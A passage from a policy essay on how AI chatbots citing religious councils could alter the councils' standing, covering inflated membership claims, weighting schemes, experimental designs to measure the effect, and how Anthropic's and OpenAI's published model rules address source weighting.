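Consulting communities is also expensive and hard to do at scale. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that about 1,000 people reviewed the company's proposed rules and its models' behaviour, and acknowledges that they did not yet reflect broad perspectives. A random sample of 1,000 people worldwide would include only about three members of a faith with 0.3% of the world's population, so each community would need its own survey. A panel can also become a fourth council, backed by a company but without followers, since journalists might quote its published conclusions as the community's view.

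### Split councils and inflated numbers

Once weights depend on size, councils have a reason to exaggerate it. Suppose the Assembly has 20,000 followers but reports 30,000, and the developer believes it. The reported total is now 110,000, and the Assembly gets 27.3% of the citations instead of 20%. After one round its true standing is

0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 27.3 = 21.5%

so the false claim has made itself slightly more accurate. Councils that report honestly lose members, which puts pressure on them to exaggerate too.

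An independent survey is the obvious defence, though a council could still urge its followers to answer. Bodies can gain weight by splitting if each receives an equal weight or a guaranteed minimum, and by merging if weights depend on the square of standing. Weights strictly proportional to standing reward neither, which is a good reason to prefer them. A designer who wants minimums could attach them to positions instead of bodies, so that five bodies with the same rule on cremation share one minimum. Bodies would then have a reason to invent small differences of doctrine, but that is harder than registering a new name.

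### Measuring the effect

Data collected after launch never contradict what Perdomo and colleagues call a stable model, so the developer needs a record from before launch. Records from two dates before launch are preferable, so that the developer doesn't mistake an existing trend for the chatbot's effect.

She could then introduce the chatbot's citations in stages. Suppose she matches 40 towns by size and by the councils' standings, and randomly chooses 20 to start a year early. If the scholars' following rises from 30% to 33% in those towns and from 30% to 31% in the others, the estimated effect is two percentage points. This estimate would be too low if the effect spread between towns, such as through a national newspaper article or a donor who supports the scholars everywhere, because both groups would gain. It would also leave out changes that take longer than a year, unless some towns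 stayed without the system.

Assigning individuals at random is easier, because a company can show different names to different users. But if a woman reads about the scholars and then persuades her sister, who is in the other group, the comparison again understates the effect. Detecting small effects also requires large samples. With 30% of members following the scholars, a study would need about 33,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change at the usual 5% threshold. The two groups together would include most of a community of 100,000, although asking the same people before and after would reduce the number considerably.

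The outcomes should cover every link in the mechanism:

| What to track | What it would miss |
|---|---|
| Clicks and searches for a council's name | People who remember the name but don't look it up |
| Donations | Gifts made privately, and why people gave |
| Invitations from officials, journalists and conferences | Private contacts |
| Membership | Sympathisers who never join, and members who join for a school or burial fund |
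| Surveys of whom members trust to decide | People who conceal their doubts, and any effect of being asked |

A developer's own meetings need a different design, because a single public invitation can't start in some towns and not in others. If more suitable groups want to attend than there are seats, the developer could fill the seats by lottery and compare the winners' later donations and press coverage with the losers'. A lottery would also stop the organisers from favouring their friends. But with a dozen seats, only a very large effect would stand out from chance, and the lottery might exclude the group the developer most needed to hear.

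Pandey and colleagues warned that even the owner of the most popular search engine could not run a clean experiment on it, because earlier rankings have lasting effects on what people visit and link to. The same problem applies to AI systems already in wide use. Researchers can still vary which councils a new religious chatbot names, but this would measure only the effect of that change, not the effect of chatbots as a whole. Because such a study would deliberately vary what people read about their own religion, the members and councils involved should be able to refuse.

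### What developers' published rules cover

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude comes close to several of these remedies. By default, Claude should keep its opinions on contested political topics to itself and offer balanced perspectives where relevant. The constitution also says that nudging people towards Claude's views could have an outsized effect because Claude talks to so many of them. That concern may not cover nudging people towards a council, which Claude can do without expressing any view.

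Businesses that build on Claude can switch off balanced perspectives, for example for debate practice. The constitution says that Anthropic may give Claude guidance on weighting search results of differing reliability, and that it may not publish all such guidance widely. Even if the elders' website is a perfectly reliable source for what the elders teach, that doesn't settle their standing or how much room their teaching should get. University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* criticises Anthropic for leaving unclear what sources its further guidelines draw on and how it ranks them.

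OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes an earlier version as calling for "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources". To apply this to the councils, somebody must decide whether 2% of members makes a viewpoint significant. OpenAI's *Our approach to the model spec*, from 2026, puts a "Chain of Command" at the centre of the Model Spec. It determines whose instructions the model should follow when those of OpenAI, a developer or a user conflict, which is a different problem from choosing among outside bodies that claim to speak for a community.

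Mushkani would judge such rules by whether the people they affect can contest and revise them, and considers consultation tokenistic if the main decisions are already fixed. Abiri similarly asks for reasons, an identifiable author and a real chance of reconsideration. In the councils' case, that would mean publishing the weights, naming whoever set them and hearing appeals. Publication would make the weights easier to game, and the councils with the best lawyers would probably appeal most often. Without publication, though, a council that lost followers because the weights changed might never find out why.
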